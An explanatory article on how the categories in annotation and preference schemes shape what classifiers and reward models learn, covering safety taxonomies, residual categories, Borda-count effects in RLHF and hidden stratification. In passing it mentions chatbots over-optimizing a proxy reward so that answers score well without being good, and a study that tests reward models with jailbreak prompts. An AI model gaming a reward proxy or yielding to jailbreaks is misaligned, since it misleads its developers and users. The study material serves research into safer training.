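# How the choice of categories in labeling schemes shapes what learned objectives capture

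## What a labeling scheme is and how a model learns from one

A labeling scheme is a set of categories, with definitions and rules for applying them. Annotators, who may be people or other models, use it to sort the examples that train a machine-learning system. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) gives the simple example of a photograph of a dog, stored with the label "dog" in a collection built to teach a model to tell dogs from cats. After training on enough such pairs, the model can label photographs that were not in the collection. It learns the distinction from how the annotators labeled the examples, without being given a written definition of a dog.

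Chatbot developers use the same method for qualities that are much harder to define, such as harm or helpfulness. Each of these is a construct, something a label is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, so somebody has to choose categories to stand in for it. Those categories help determine the model's learned objective, which is what the trained model in effect scores highly or pursues, whatever its designers intended.

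### One reply and three annotators

Suppose a user who takes blood pressure tablets asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The chatbot answers only that an occasional standard dose is fine for most adults. The developer sends this exchange to three annotators with a guideline that offers the labels "safe", "harmful" and "other".

The first annotator checks the statement, finds it accurate and picks "safe". The second picks "harmful", because ibuprofen can be risky with some blood pressure drugs and the chatbot never asked which ones the user takes. The third thinks the reply suits most people but endangers a few, and can't find a label that means this. "Other" seems to be for spam and gibberish, so the third annotator settles for "safe". "Safe" wins by two votes to one and is the only label that goes into the training set. The criterion, the objection and the hesitation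 behind the votes have become hidden context, meaning that they affected the judgment but the label does not record them.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes 34,248 samples that NVIDIA assembled to train safety filters for chatbots. Twelve annotators labeled the samples, with at least three assigned to each, and agreed about 74% of the time. The safety taxonomy (a labeling scheme that divides harmful content into named kinds) had twelve core categories, plus "Other" for content that was harmful in some unlisted way and "Needs Caution" for content annotators were unsure about. For training, the researchers then reduced these labels to safe or unsafe, counting "Other" as unsafe and "Needs Caution" as safe.

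They did this openly to build a permissive filter, and they point out that a stricter developer could map "Needs Caution" the other way. Still, an annotator who is uneasy about the ibuprofen reply and can't find a category for it might use either option to record that unease, even though one trains the filter to block the reply and the other trains it to allow it.

### From labels to a trained chatbot

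After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer questions instead. Developers collect questions paired with good answers and adjust the model so that it predicts those answers piece by piece. They can use labels to decide which answers count as good. If they keep every reply marked "safe", the ibuprofen reply becomes one of the examples the model learns to imitate.

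Preference data records which of two responses an annotator judged better. It is useful because good answers are often easier to recognize than to write. Each record usually holds the question, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. A comparison form is therefore also a labeling scheme, with "better" and "worse" as its only categories. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree on such comparisons, found many sensible causes, including requests with two valid readings, differences of taste in style or layout, and disputes over whether the model should have refused. The same two labels are used for all of them.

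A reward model turns these records into a score. It is usually a language model refitted to output one number, r, for a question and a response. The standard version, as Lambert sets it out, assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. If annotators choose A three times in four, the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is about 1.1. The difference is the same whether the annotators who chose B were careless or were applying a different standard that the form did not mention. When the labels are categories, as in the ibuprofen example, a developer can instead train the model to predict the probability of "safe" and use that as the score.

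Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times. Lambert calls the score a proxy at best. Optimizing too hard for it produces answers that score well but aren't good, so developers also limit how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) treats merging several annotators' judgments, for instance by majority rule, as a separate step before the reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, and others use a language model as the annotator, but both still depend on the categories somebody wrote down.

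One "safe" label on one ibuprofen reply hardly changes what a model learns, but thousands of labels do, and at that scale the scheme matters more than any single label. Careless mistakes vary and partly cancel out, but a missing category causes the same error every time. If the scheme has no category for replies that are right for most people and dangerous for some, labelers have to put them in a category that means something else. "Safe" then becomes a coarse label that merges cases a finer scheme would separate. If a brisk general answer and a careful one that first asks about other drugs both count as "safe", training on that score doesn't push the model toward asking.

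### Four choices that come before any labeling

The people who design a labeling scheme decide which categories exist, and schemes treat medical advice very differently. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists "specialized advice" among its contextual hazards, which a tester may switch off where they don't apply. NVIDIA's twelve core categories did not include one for medical advice. Ghosh and colleagues added "Unauthorized Advice" to the taxonomy later, as one of nine categories they drew from what annotators had written under "Other".

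A labeling scheme also includes definitions of its categories. According to Lambert, companies that buy annotation agree with their suppliers on long instructions full of corner cases and priorities. But Coyne describes two projects from 2022 that differed in how much guidance they gave. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, while Anthropic's mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The label "harmless" can therefore have different meanings in different datasets.

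Another choice is whether the categories exclude one another. For official statistics, the UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require each unit to belong to only one category, since totals would otherwise count some units twice. Safety taxonomies are often looser. Ghosh and colleagues allowed several categories per sample but told annotators to pick as few as they could. The ibuprofen guideline has exclusive labels, so an annotator must choose between saying that the reply is accurate and saying that it could hurt someone, even though both are true.

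The UN guidelines also require a place for every unit, and the easy way to meet that requirement is to add a residual category for whatever fits none of the others. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists many names for it, including "none of the above", "not elsewhere specified" and "don't know", and shows how much one such category can mix together. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and a job went there if too few people held it. Star observes that "Prime Minister" is residual by that rule. A similar rule for diseases would make a handful of bubonic plague cases residual too. A residual category makes any list complete on paper, but readers of the totals cannot tell trivial cases from new and important ones.

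A boundary case is an example that informed people place in different categories of the same scheme. It plausibly fits two categories, whereas a residual case fits none, so the two need separate handling. Boundary cases are common. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment was whether a chatbot's reply met one criterion on a rubric, a list of named criteria scored one by one. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and to disagree on middling ones, though this is partly a result of measuring a reply's quality by how many physicians passed it. Some dataset builders delete such cases. *Diverging Preferences* notes that the original release of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, left out the samples with high disagreement.

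### Three faults that look alike

A label can be wrong because a tired annotator chose the wrong category, even though the scheme included the right one and defined it clearly. More votes, better annotator training or a second review will usually fix this kind of error.

It can also come from a biased annotator who leans the same way case after case. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn the systematic kind as structure. Adding votes from like-minded people does not remove the bias, but recruiting different people may.

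The remaining fault lies in the scheme. Annotators may all follow the instructions, and perhaps agree, but the labels still miss the distinction that matters because no category expresses it. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so annotators could not agree whether a broken-up exchange counted once or three times. The team enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement, but then a sexual insinuation repeated three times counted only once. This lost information that mattered to the study because, as the researcher pointed out, repetition is part of what sways a listener.

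This is why agreement is a poor test of whether labels capture a concept. As Harvey and colleagues argue, it bears on whether a measurement is repeatable, and annotators can reliably repeat the same misreading. Mistaking a problem with the task for annotator error also harms workers. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who blamed widespread disagreement on annotators and refused to pay large numbers of them, when unclear instructions or unanswerable items were the more likely cause. Having new annotators relabel the items would have reproduced the problem.

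HealthBench gives a rough idea of how much each source of disagreement contributes, at least when doctors grade chatbots. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the particular case. Generally harsh or lenient graders therefore explained little of the disagreement, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with either problem, compared with 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, when the medicine itself was unsettled.

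Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the rest may not all be due to the labeling scheme. Nearly all cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so inconsistent grading could account for a good part of the remainder. The remainder would also include the effect of any physician who was strict only about certain kinds of case. The choice of criterion explained little of the disagreement, which suggests that rewording the criteria would not have eliminated it. But every criterion offered the same two answers, met and not met, so these data can't show what would have happened if physicians had been able to answer that it depends on something the user didn't say.

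The effect of category choice on a learned objective concerns the last of these faults, scheme failure. To find it, someone has to change the categories, sort the same cases again and compare the results, which is a different procedure from those used to catch slips or biased annotators.

### Where the evidence comes from

Statistical agencies have long measured how changing the categories affects their figures. Classifications of diseases, crimes and census populations have been revised and disputed for more than a century, and a new edition can break the continuity of figures that governments rely on. The UN guidelines require a table of correspondences between successive versions of an international classification. Some agencies also use double coding, in which they classify the same cases under the old scheme and the new. Because the cases are the same, a jump in the count comes from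 the scheme or from how coders apply it. These records show how large the effects get when money and law depend on the result, but not what a model would learn from the figures. The clerks and doctors who produced the figures also had incentives that a paid annotator does not share.

A mathematical proof can show that no algorithm can recover a certain distinction from certain labels, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Whether they hold for a real labeling guideline has to be established separately. Philosophers ask whether any set of categories could be free of somebody's purposes, a question that counting can't settle.

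Experiments on annotators are closer to practice. If researchers give similar people the same items on different forms and the labels differ, they can say with some confidence that the form caused the difference, though different labels may not produce a different model. Audits of datasets and working systems show which categories companies use and whom those categories serve badly. But audits nearly always lack a second system trained on the same material under other categories, and without one it is hard to separate the effect of the scheme from that of the raw data. Training experiments provide that comparison. They are the most direct evidence available on learned objectives, but a difference found in one model with one pair of schemes may shrink or vanish in another.

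## What a set of labels allows a model to learn, in theory

Most classifiers learn by minimizing log loss. For each example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's label. A model that puts 0.9 on "harmful" and 0.1 on "safe" has a loss of 0.11 if the annotator picked "harmful" and 2.30 if the annotator picked "safe".

Suppose annotators would call a certain reply "harmful" a fraction p of the time, and the model outputs the probability q. Its average loss on that reply is

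L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, training therefore pushes the output toward P(label | input), the probability that an annotator gives this label to this input. The loss is lowest when two replies with the same p get the same output, however much they differ in other ways.

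### Merging labels

When a developer merges categories, the new label Y′ is a function of the old one, Y′ = g(Y). NVIDIA's reduction of its safety categories to "safe" and "unsafe" is a function of this kind. The best output for a merged label c is a sum over the old labels y that went into it:

P(Y′ = c | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all y with g(y) = c

Anyone who has the parts can work out the sum, but the sum doesn't determine the parts. Information theory has a general version of this, the data-processing inequality:

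I(X; Y′) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The merged label can't carry more information about the input than the original label did, and no later processing of the merged label can recover information lost in the merge. The two sides are equal only when the lost distinction had nothing to do with the input. For example, merging "harmful, Monday shift" with "harmful, Tuesday shift" loses no information about the input if both shifts get the same mix of replies.

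Labels carry little information. A label with K possible values supplies at most log₂ K bits per example, as Mehta and Bonner (2026) point out in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. A choice between "safe" and "harmful" supplies at most one bit, and a choice among a thousand categories supplies at most about ten.

Some datasets mix coarse and fine labels, so that one annotator writes "cargo ship" where another names the specific type. According to *Arbor* (2026), ordinary training handles this correctly when every fine class within the coarse one is equally likely to get the coarse label. This condition fails when a type has no name in the scheme, because annotators then always use the coarse label for it. In that case, the labels determine only the total probability of the unnamed types, and collecting more of the same labels won't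 separate them.

### Blunt replies and dangerous replies

Suppose a guideline has only two labels, "harmful" and "safe", and annotators label blunt replies and dangerous replies "harmful" at the same rate, 90% of the time. A dangerous reply does 50 times as much damage as a blunt one, but a well-trained classifier gives both a score of 0.9.

A developer who uses this score as a penalty will train a chatbot to treat dangerous and blunt replies as equally bad. Ten dangerous replies receive a total penalty of 9.0 and eleven blunt ones receive 9.9, so replacing the blunt replies with the dangerous ones lowers the penalty. But if a blunt reply counts as one unit of damage, a dangerous one counts as 50, so the swap raises the total damage from 11 units to 500.

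Now split "harmful" into "rude" and "dangerous", and assume the same 90% of annotators pick the fitting one. The developer can weight the two labels by the damage they stand for:

| Reply | P(harmful) | P(rude) | P(dangerous) | Score with weights 1 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 45 |

The exact tie simplifies the example. If annotators called 99% of dangerous replies harmful and only 60% of blunt ones, the merged label would at least rank the two kinds correctly. But the gap between 0.99 and 0.60 measures how readily annotators agree that a reply is harmful, which need not match how much harm it does. Nearly all annotators may agree that a slur is harmful, while half of them may miss a subtly wrong drug dose.

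Splitting the label makes the difference visible, but someone still has to choose the weights of 1 and 50. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, has five ordered labels from "Safe" to "Harmful", with severity weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its harmfulness score is the average weight under the predicted probabilities. The designers chose the even spacing, which makes "Harmful" count as exactly twice as bad as "Sensitive". Averaging can also merge cases that the labels separate, since a reply that is certain to be "Sensitive" scores 0.5, and so does one that is equally likely to be "Safe" or "Harmful".

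### What "other" contains

A residual category is a merged label whose parts nobody has listed. If the unlisted kinds are numbered k, then the examples in it follow a mixture:

P(x | other) = Σ w_k P(x | k)

where w_k is the share of kind k among everything labeled "other". Say the category holds 70% spam, 20% gibberish and 10% medical advice. A model trained to recognize "other" will mostly see spam, and its best output for any input is the total probability of the three kinds. Nothing in the loss asks it to tell bad medical advice from gibberish. The weights also depend on where the data came from, so the same category can mean something else in next month's sample, even if the guideline hasn't changed by a word.

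Adding a category can also make existing labels wrong. Suppose the developer now creates "medical advice" and labels new data under the longer list. Annotators in the first round correctly put medical replies in "other", so a tenth of the old "other" labels are now wrong. If half the medical replies in the combined training set carry the old label, the model's best output for "medical advice" on those replies is 0.5, even though every annotator followed the instructions.

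In image segmentation, a model assigns a category to every pixel, and pixels that belong to no listed object are labeled "background". The meaning of "background" therefore depends on which objects are listed. Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, trained models in stages, with each stage labeling only its new classes. A person labeled "person" in the first stage could be labeled "background" in the second. They changed the loss so that, for a pixel labeled "background", it treats either background or any class from an earlier stage as a correct prediction. They also trained the new model to match the old model's predictions, treating the old model's "background" as a match for either background or any new class. They reported clear gains over earlier methods on two standard datasets.

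In the chatbot data, an old "other" label can likewise be read as "other or medical advice", with a loss of −log(q_other + q_medical), so that it no longer pushes the model away from the new category. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) found that labeling new data under the new scheme worked better than relabeling the old data, provided the training method used the known relationship between the old and new labels.

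This repair depends on knowing how the old and new categories are related, and it assumes that every reply in the new category used to be labeled "other". But the third annotator of the ibuprofen reply chose "safe" because no category fit better. Replies like that one are scattered through the listed categories, and the sum above leaves them out.

### Preferences and hidden context

Comparing responses avoids having to define "harmful", but it also loses information. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for reward models, assumes that each response has one underlying level of quality and that disagreement between annotators is noise around it.

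*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers the case where an option's value depends on hidden context, such as the annotator's identity or mood. It proves that scores fitted to annotators' comparisons then order the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, changing any one score by a little makes no difference. Working out that condition for option a gives

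Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_c))) = Σ P(a preferred to c), over all other options c

The left side is the total of the model's predicted win rates for a, and the right side is the total of the real ones. Only these totals have to match, not the win rates for each pairing. Since the left side rises with a's score, r_a, an option with a higher real total must get a higher score.

Take three replies to the ibuprofen question. Reply A gives the brisk answer, B first asks which other drugs the user takes, and C refuses and recommends a doctor. In 60% of judgments the annotator values directness and ranks A over B over C. In the other 40% the annotator values caution and ranks B over C over A.

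| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brisk answer | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, asks first | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, refuses | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A wins both of its pairings by 60 to 40, but B has the highest total win rate and so gets the highest reward. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and zero for C. The model therefore predicts that annotators prefer A to B 42% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. Without C, A's total is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A gets the highest reward. Whether the chatbot learns to ask about other drugs therefore depends on whether the comparison set included refusals.

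One argument for this outcome is that B is nobody's last choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability, at the risk of favoring blandness. Others, including *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), count it as a defect that the rule can pass over an option that beats every rival head to head. A developer who fits a reward model has picked a voting rule, probably without meaning to. Annotators could also exploit the rule. If those who value directness falsely ranked refusals above B, B's total would drop to 0.8 and A would win.

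### Which pairs the annotators see

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, a model that can give any option any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any sampling distribution, as long as both responses in a pair are drawn from the same distribution. An option's Borda count is then its chance of beating a randomly sampled response, so common responses have more weight. In the example, B comes first only if refusals make up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and A comes first if they make up less.

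Real responses come from a language model that produces many paraphrases of the same few answers. If it words refusals in a dozen ways, refusals make up a larger share of the responses and B's reward rises, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness of the Borda rule that gets worse as models produce more fluent paraphrases. If developers deliberately choose which pairs to compare, for instance by comparing a new model's output only with an old one's, the theorem's assumptions don't hold and the ranking may follow some other rule.

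Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the result again, because each pairing then counts as a full win or a full loss. The fitted scores follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many contests an option wins. Here A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems flatten votes in this way. The same annotators' opinions would therefore lead to a higher reward for the brisk answer under one procedure and for the careful answer under the other.

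### What comparisons leave out

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, the information is worth 100 to the poorest fifth of users and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 19.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If users had rated it on a numerical scale and the developer had fitted the ratings by least squares, the model would have learned the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the order of the averages from comparisons alone. They don't treat the average as a safe default either, since the users with the most extreme preferences can determine the outcome.

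Pairwise data can also look the same for populations of annotators who disagree in different ways. Suppose half of one population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied in a second population where half rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B, although the compromise option is B in the first population and A in the second. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying such hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses.

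Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They collected "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model rated the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so on 52.4% of prompts when trained on the helpfulness data, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% when trained on both. The model trained on the harmlessness data was about as accurate as guessing when judging helpfulness, at 49.5%.

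The spread of scores revealed the hidden criterion. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Ranking responses by the pessimistic end of their spread cut the failure rate to 13.4% in the better version and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Ranking them by the middle of the spread produced failure rates of 30.5% and 32.1%, both worse than the ordinary model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from someone's decision to add caution wherever annotators seemed to disagree.

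The method also treats each response separately. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that it can't track one group of people across several decisions. If two steps in a row each please half the users, the method can't determine whether it pleased the same half both times. They accept that this matters little for a chatbot that gives a single answer, and much more for a system that acts over many steps.

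### Networks hold more than their labels name

These results describe what the loss rewards a network for learning. Trained networks often learn much more than that, which is the main reason to doubt that coarse labels matter as much as the mathematics suggests.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a standard set of small photographs into five pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They trained a network on the five merged labels until it made no errors on its training data. They took the values in its last internal layer, split each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, and trained a simple classifier on the clusters. The classifier sorted new photographs into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

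However, airplanes and dogs look very different. When Yang and colleagues used natural groupings from a larger dataset, the network separated buses from bicycles but not bicycles from motorcycles or crabs from lobsters. One of the network designs they tried didn't show the effect at all. They also told the clustering procedure how many classes to look for. The kinds of reply that a safety label merges may well be similar to each other, as crabs and lobsters are, and so harder for a model to separate.

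Mehta and Bonner find that coarse labels can be an advantage. They trained hundreds of image networks on between 2 and 64 broad classes. With as few as eight classes, the networks' internal patterns matched brain recordings from people and macaques as well as or better than those of a network trained on 1,000 classes. The networks trained on broad classes also came closer to human judgments of which objects look similar. These results depended on how the classes were chosen. When the researchers formed classes from raw pixel statistics, the networks matched the brain recordings less well than an untrained network did. The most successful classes came from the internal patterns of networks already trained on images, so the eight labels contained some of what those earlier networks had learned.

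Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* that a simplified two-layer network trained on coarse labels learns the common features of a class but not the rare ones. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs can rely on the shape of the ears and then fail on a close-up of fur. Fine labels such as "Persian cat" encourage the network to learn the rarer features, because they are no longer rare within that narrower class. Real networks are far more complicated, but this result and Yang and colleagues' findings both suggest that networks trained on coarse labels tend to learn distinctions that stand out in the data and can miss subtle ones.

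### Hidden stratification

In medical imaging, "hidden stratification" means that a label covers groups that a model handles very differently. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random film with the condition above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist reviewing the films the model missed noticed that most showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on films with a drain and 0.77 on films without one.

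The patients without a drain were untreated, and their lives were at risk. They made up only 20% of the positive test cases, so the problem didn't show in the overall figure. The label "collapsed lung" was accurate for both groups, but a drain strongly predicts that label, so the loss rewarded the model for relying on drains.

The network's internal values also separated treated from untreated patients quite well, even though no label recorded treatment. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered those values, drains appeared in 84% of the cluster with few errors and in 17% of the cluster with many. The network still did badly on the untreated patients.

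Clustering doesn't reliably find such groups. On a second dataset, of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for films showing surgical hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, but the clusters barely separated either group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this happens because training encourages networks to ignore variation that doesn't help predict the label, so the learned features that auditors examine may lack evidence of a neglected group.

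### Representing a distinction and acting on it

Language models start with far more concepts than an image classifier does. Their pretraining text is full of people discussing rudeness and danger, so a reward model probably has both concepts before training on any labels. Even so, in the blunt-and-dangerous example, it could separate the two kinds of reply perfectly in its internal layers and still output 0.9 for both, because that output minimizes its loss. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) notes that most pipelines compress a reward model's detailed internal state into a single number, and proposes using the internal state as well. In the usual arrangement, the chatbot's training depends only on that number.

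Working chatbots can also contain information that they fail to use. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. The researchers had extracted a measure of harmfulness from the models' internal activity in the first group of languages. It still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second group, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But scores in the second group were lower, so fewer requests reached the level at which the models refuse.

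Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found something similar with pictures. They showed models a user asking for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. One model gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the rail yard scene and 26.9% for the track scene, so it ranked them correctly but labeled both safe. Another model correctly labeled the track scene unsafe. When asked the question without any safety instruction, both models explained shutter speeds and didn't mention the track. Most of the fourteen open models in the study ranked scenes better than they labeled them. Ranking is the easier task, but the gap was larger than that would explain.

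Neither study varied the categories in the training data, so they don't show that merged labels cause the gap. They do show that finding a concept inside a model is weak evidence of whether the model will act on it. It may not even be good evidence about the training. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), researchers trained language models on small tasks with a hidden state and checked whether they could read that state from the models' internal values. In one setting they could read it with 87% accuracy before any training on the task, against 14% by chance. In some runs the reward later collapsed while the information stayed intact.

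Pretraining may matter more for replies unlike any that annotators have labeled. The labels mathematically determine the best output only where they are plentiful. Elsewhere, many scoring rules fit the data equally well, and the concepts a model already has will influence which one it adopts. For example, it might judge whether a new reply is "harmful" by real danger or by some convenient clue like the chest drain.

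When a model already has a concept, a few labeled examples can be enough to correct how it applies that concept, once somebody knows which distinction to label. In many cases, Aziz and colleagues improved their harmfulness classifier with only one or two labeled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in a new language. With 32 of each, they used the classifier to steer the models as they answered. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the low-resource languages rose to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods given the same examples.

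## Whether categories can be neutral, and who may set them

Somebody has to decide which distinctions deserve a label, and many sociologists and philosophers argue that nobody can do so on technical grounds alone. Their arguments support different conclusions, and some prove less than they seem to.

### Who pays for a category

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied how institutions classify diseases, people and work. They hold that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", and that no scheme can avoid this. They don't mean it as an accusation, since they call the choice "not bad, but dangerous". Their reasoning has four steps:

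1. A usable scheme has to ignore most of the differences between the things it sorts.
2. The differences it keeps bring advantages to some people and costs to others.
3. Choosing the categories is therefore an ethical choice, even for people who regard it as clerical work.
4. Once the categories are part of forms and software, people stop noticing that anyone chose them, and the costs go unexamined.

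Bowker and Star describe an ideal classification as one that sorts by a single consistent principle and has the mutually exclusive and complete categories that the UN guidelines require. None of the working systems they examined met these conditions, and they doubt that any could.

Their study of nursing is the clearest example of the claim about advantages and disadvantages. Hospital records had no entry for much of what nurses do. One nurse complained that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room." Researchers at the University of Iowa therefore drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions, including "cough enhancement" and "mood management", so that hospitals could record this work and perhaps pay for it. But the new categories could also hurt nurses, because managers could more easily monitor their work and hand supposedly unskilled tasks to other staff.

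Bowker and Star extend the claim that every scheme favors somebody to cases where the losers are harder to find, such as the victory of VHS over Betamax videotape. If the claim is true, favoring somebody is not in itself an objection to a particular scheme. A critic of the labels "safe", "harmful" and "other" still has to show who loses under them, how much they lose, and whether another scheme would do better.

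The step about invisibility describes a tendency with many exceptions. Bowker and Star themselves note that categories become visible when they break down or when people fight over them. A category can also hide a dispute without settling it. To record stillbirths consistently, officials needed a rule for when life begins, and a statistical committee based one on the number of attempted breaths and the weight of the fetus. Clerks could apply the rule without taking a position on abortion, even though the rule itself implied one. Rules for corner cases in a labeling guideline can work the same way.

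Bowker and Star call it "torque" when a classification conflicts with the course of someone's life. Their examples are race classification under apartheid and the tuberculosis sanatorium. In the sanatorium, patients had plans for work and family, the disease progressed at its own pace, and release depended on test results that patients had to negotiate with doctors, who thought middle-class patients more reliable than poorer ones. Patients felt strain only when these timelines conflicted, and a conflict that lasted for years distorted both the patient's life and the measurements.

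Torque doesn't carry over directly to training data, because a chatbot's reply has no life to distort. The user who takes blood pressure tablets is in the patient's position, with no say in the labels but at risk if training on the label "safe" leads chatbots not to ask about other drugs. But torque builds up over long contact with one institution, and this user may ask the chatbot only once. The harm would show up as a pattern across many users, which makes it harder to notice than the harm to a patient stuck in a sanatorium.

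### Thick concepts and looping effects

The philosopher Bernard Williams popularized the term "thick concept" in the 1980s for ideas such as cruelty that describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act cruel reports, roughly, that a person knowingly caused suffering, and also condemns the act. "Wrong" is thin because it can be used to condemn an act without describing it. Most labels in a safety taxonomy, such as "toxic" or "harassing", are thick.

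Some philosophers, notably John McDowell, have argued that nobody can split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate judgment. On their view, people who grasp the point of the judgment can apply the word to new cases, but no list of neutral features would pick out the same cases. If so, an annotator can't label a comment "toxic" from a neutral standpoint. R. M. Hare held instead that such words combine a description with an attitude, and that a careful speaker can state the two separately.

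Labeling guidelines often follow Hare's approach by replacing "toxic" with observable features such as "contains a slur". This substitution fails when someone quotes a slur to complain about it, and the guideline's writers then have to decide on an exception by asking what the label was for. They therefore make a value judgment when they choose the features, even if annotators can apply those features without making one.

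Thick labels can still be reliable. People with very different politics may agree on which acts are cruel. Williams accepted that an outsider can learn to follow a community's use of a thick word without sharing the community's values. A reward model trained on "toxic" labels might do something similar, but it would learn the usage of the particular people who labeled its data.

Another difficulty is that people, unlike quarks, can respond to how they are classified. They learn how others classify them and change their behavior or their view of themselves. The category then no longer fits them as it did, so experts revise it, and the process starts again. The philosopher of science Ian Hacking called this the looping effect and took many of his examples from psychiatric diagnosis.

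A stored chatbot reply, like a quark, doesn't react to being labeled, but the people who write prompts and replies can. Bowker and Star describe an early case of people reacting to a label. In the nineteenth century, ships returning from Mecca had to wait in quarantine until officials gave them a clean bill of health, and a black market in clean bills soon appeared. This was evasion rather than a full loop in Hacking's sense, since no sailor needed to see himself differently, but it still made the label a worse guide to who was infected. Looping gives a reason to expect that an accurate scheme may stop being accurate because people use it, though it doesn't prove that a category was biased to begin with. How fast accuracy declines has to be observed.

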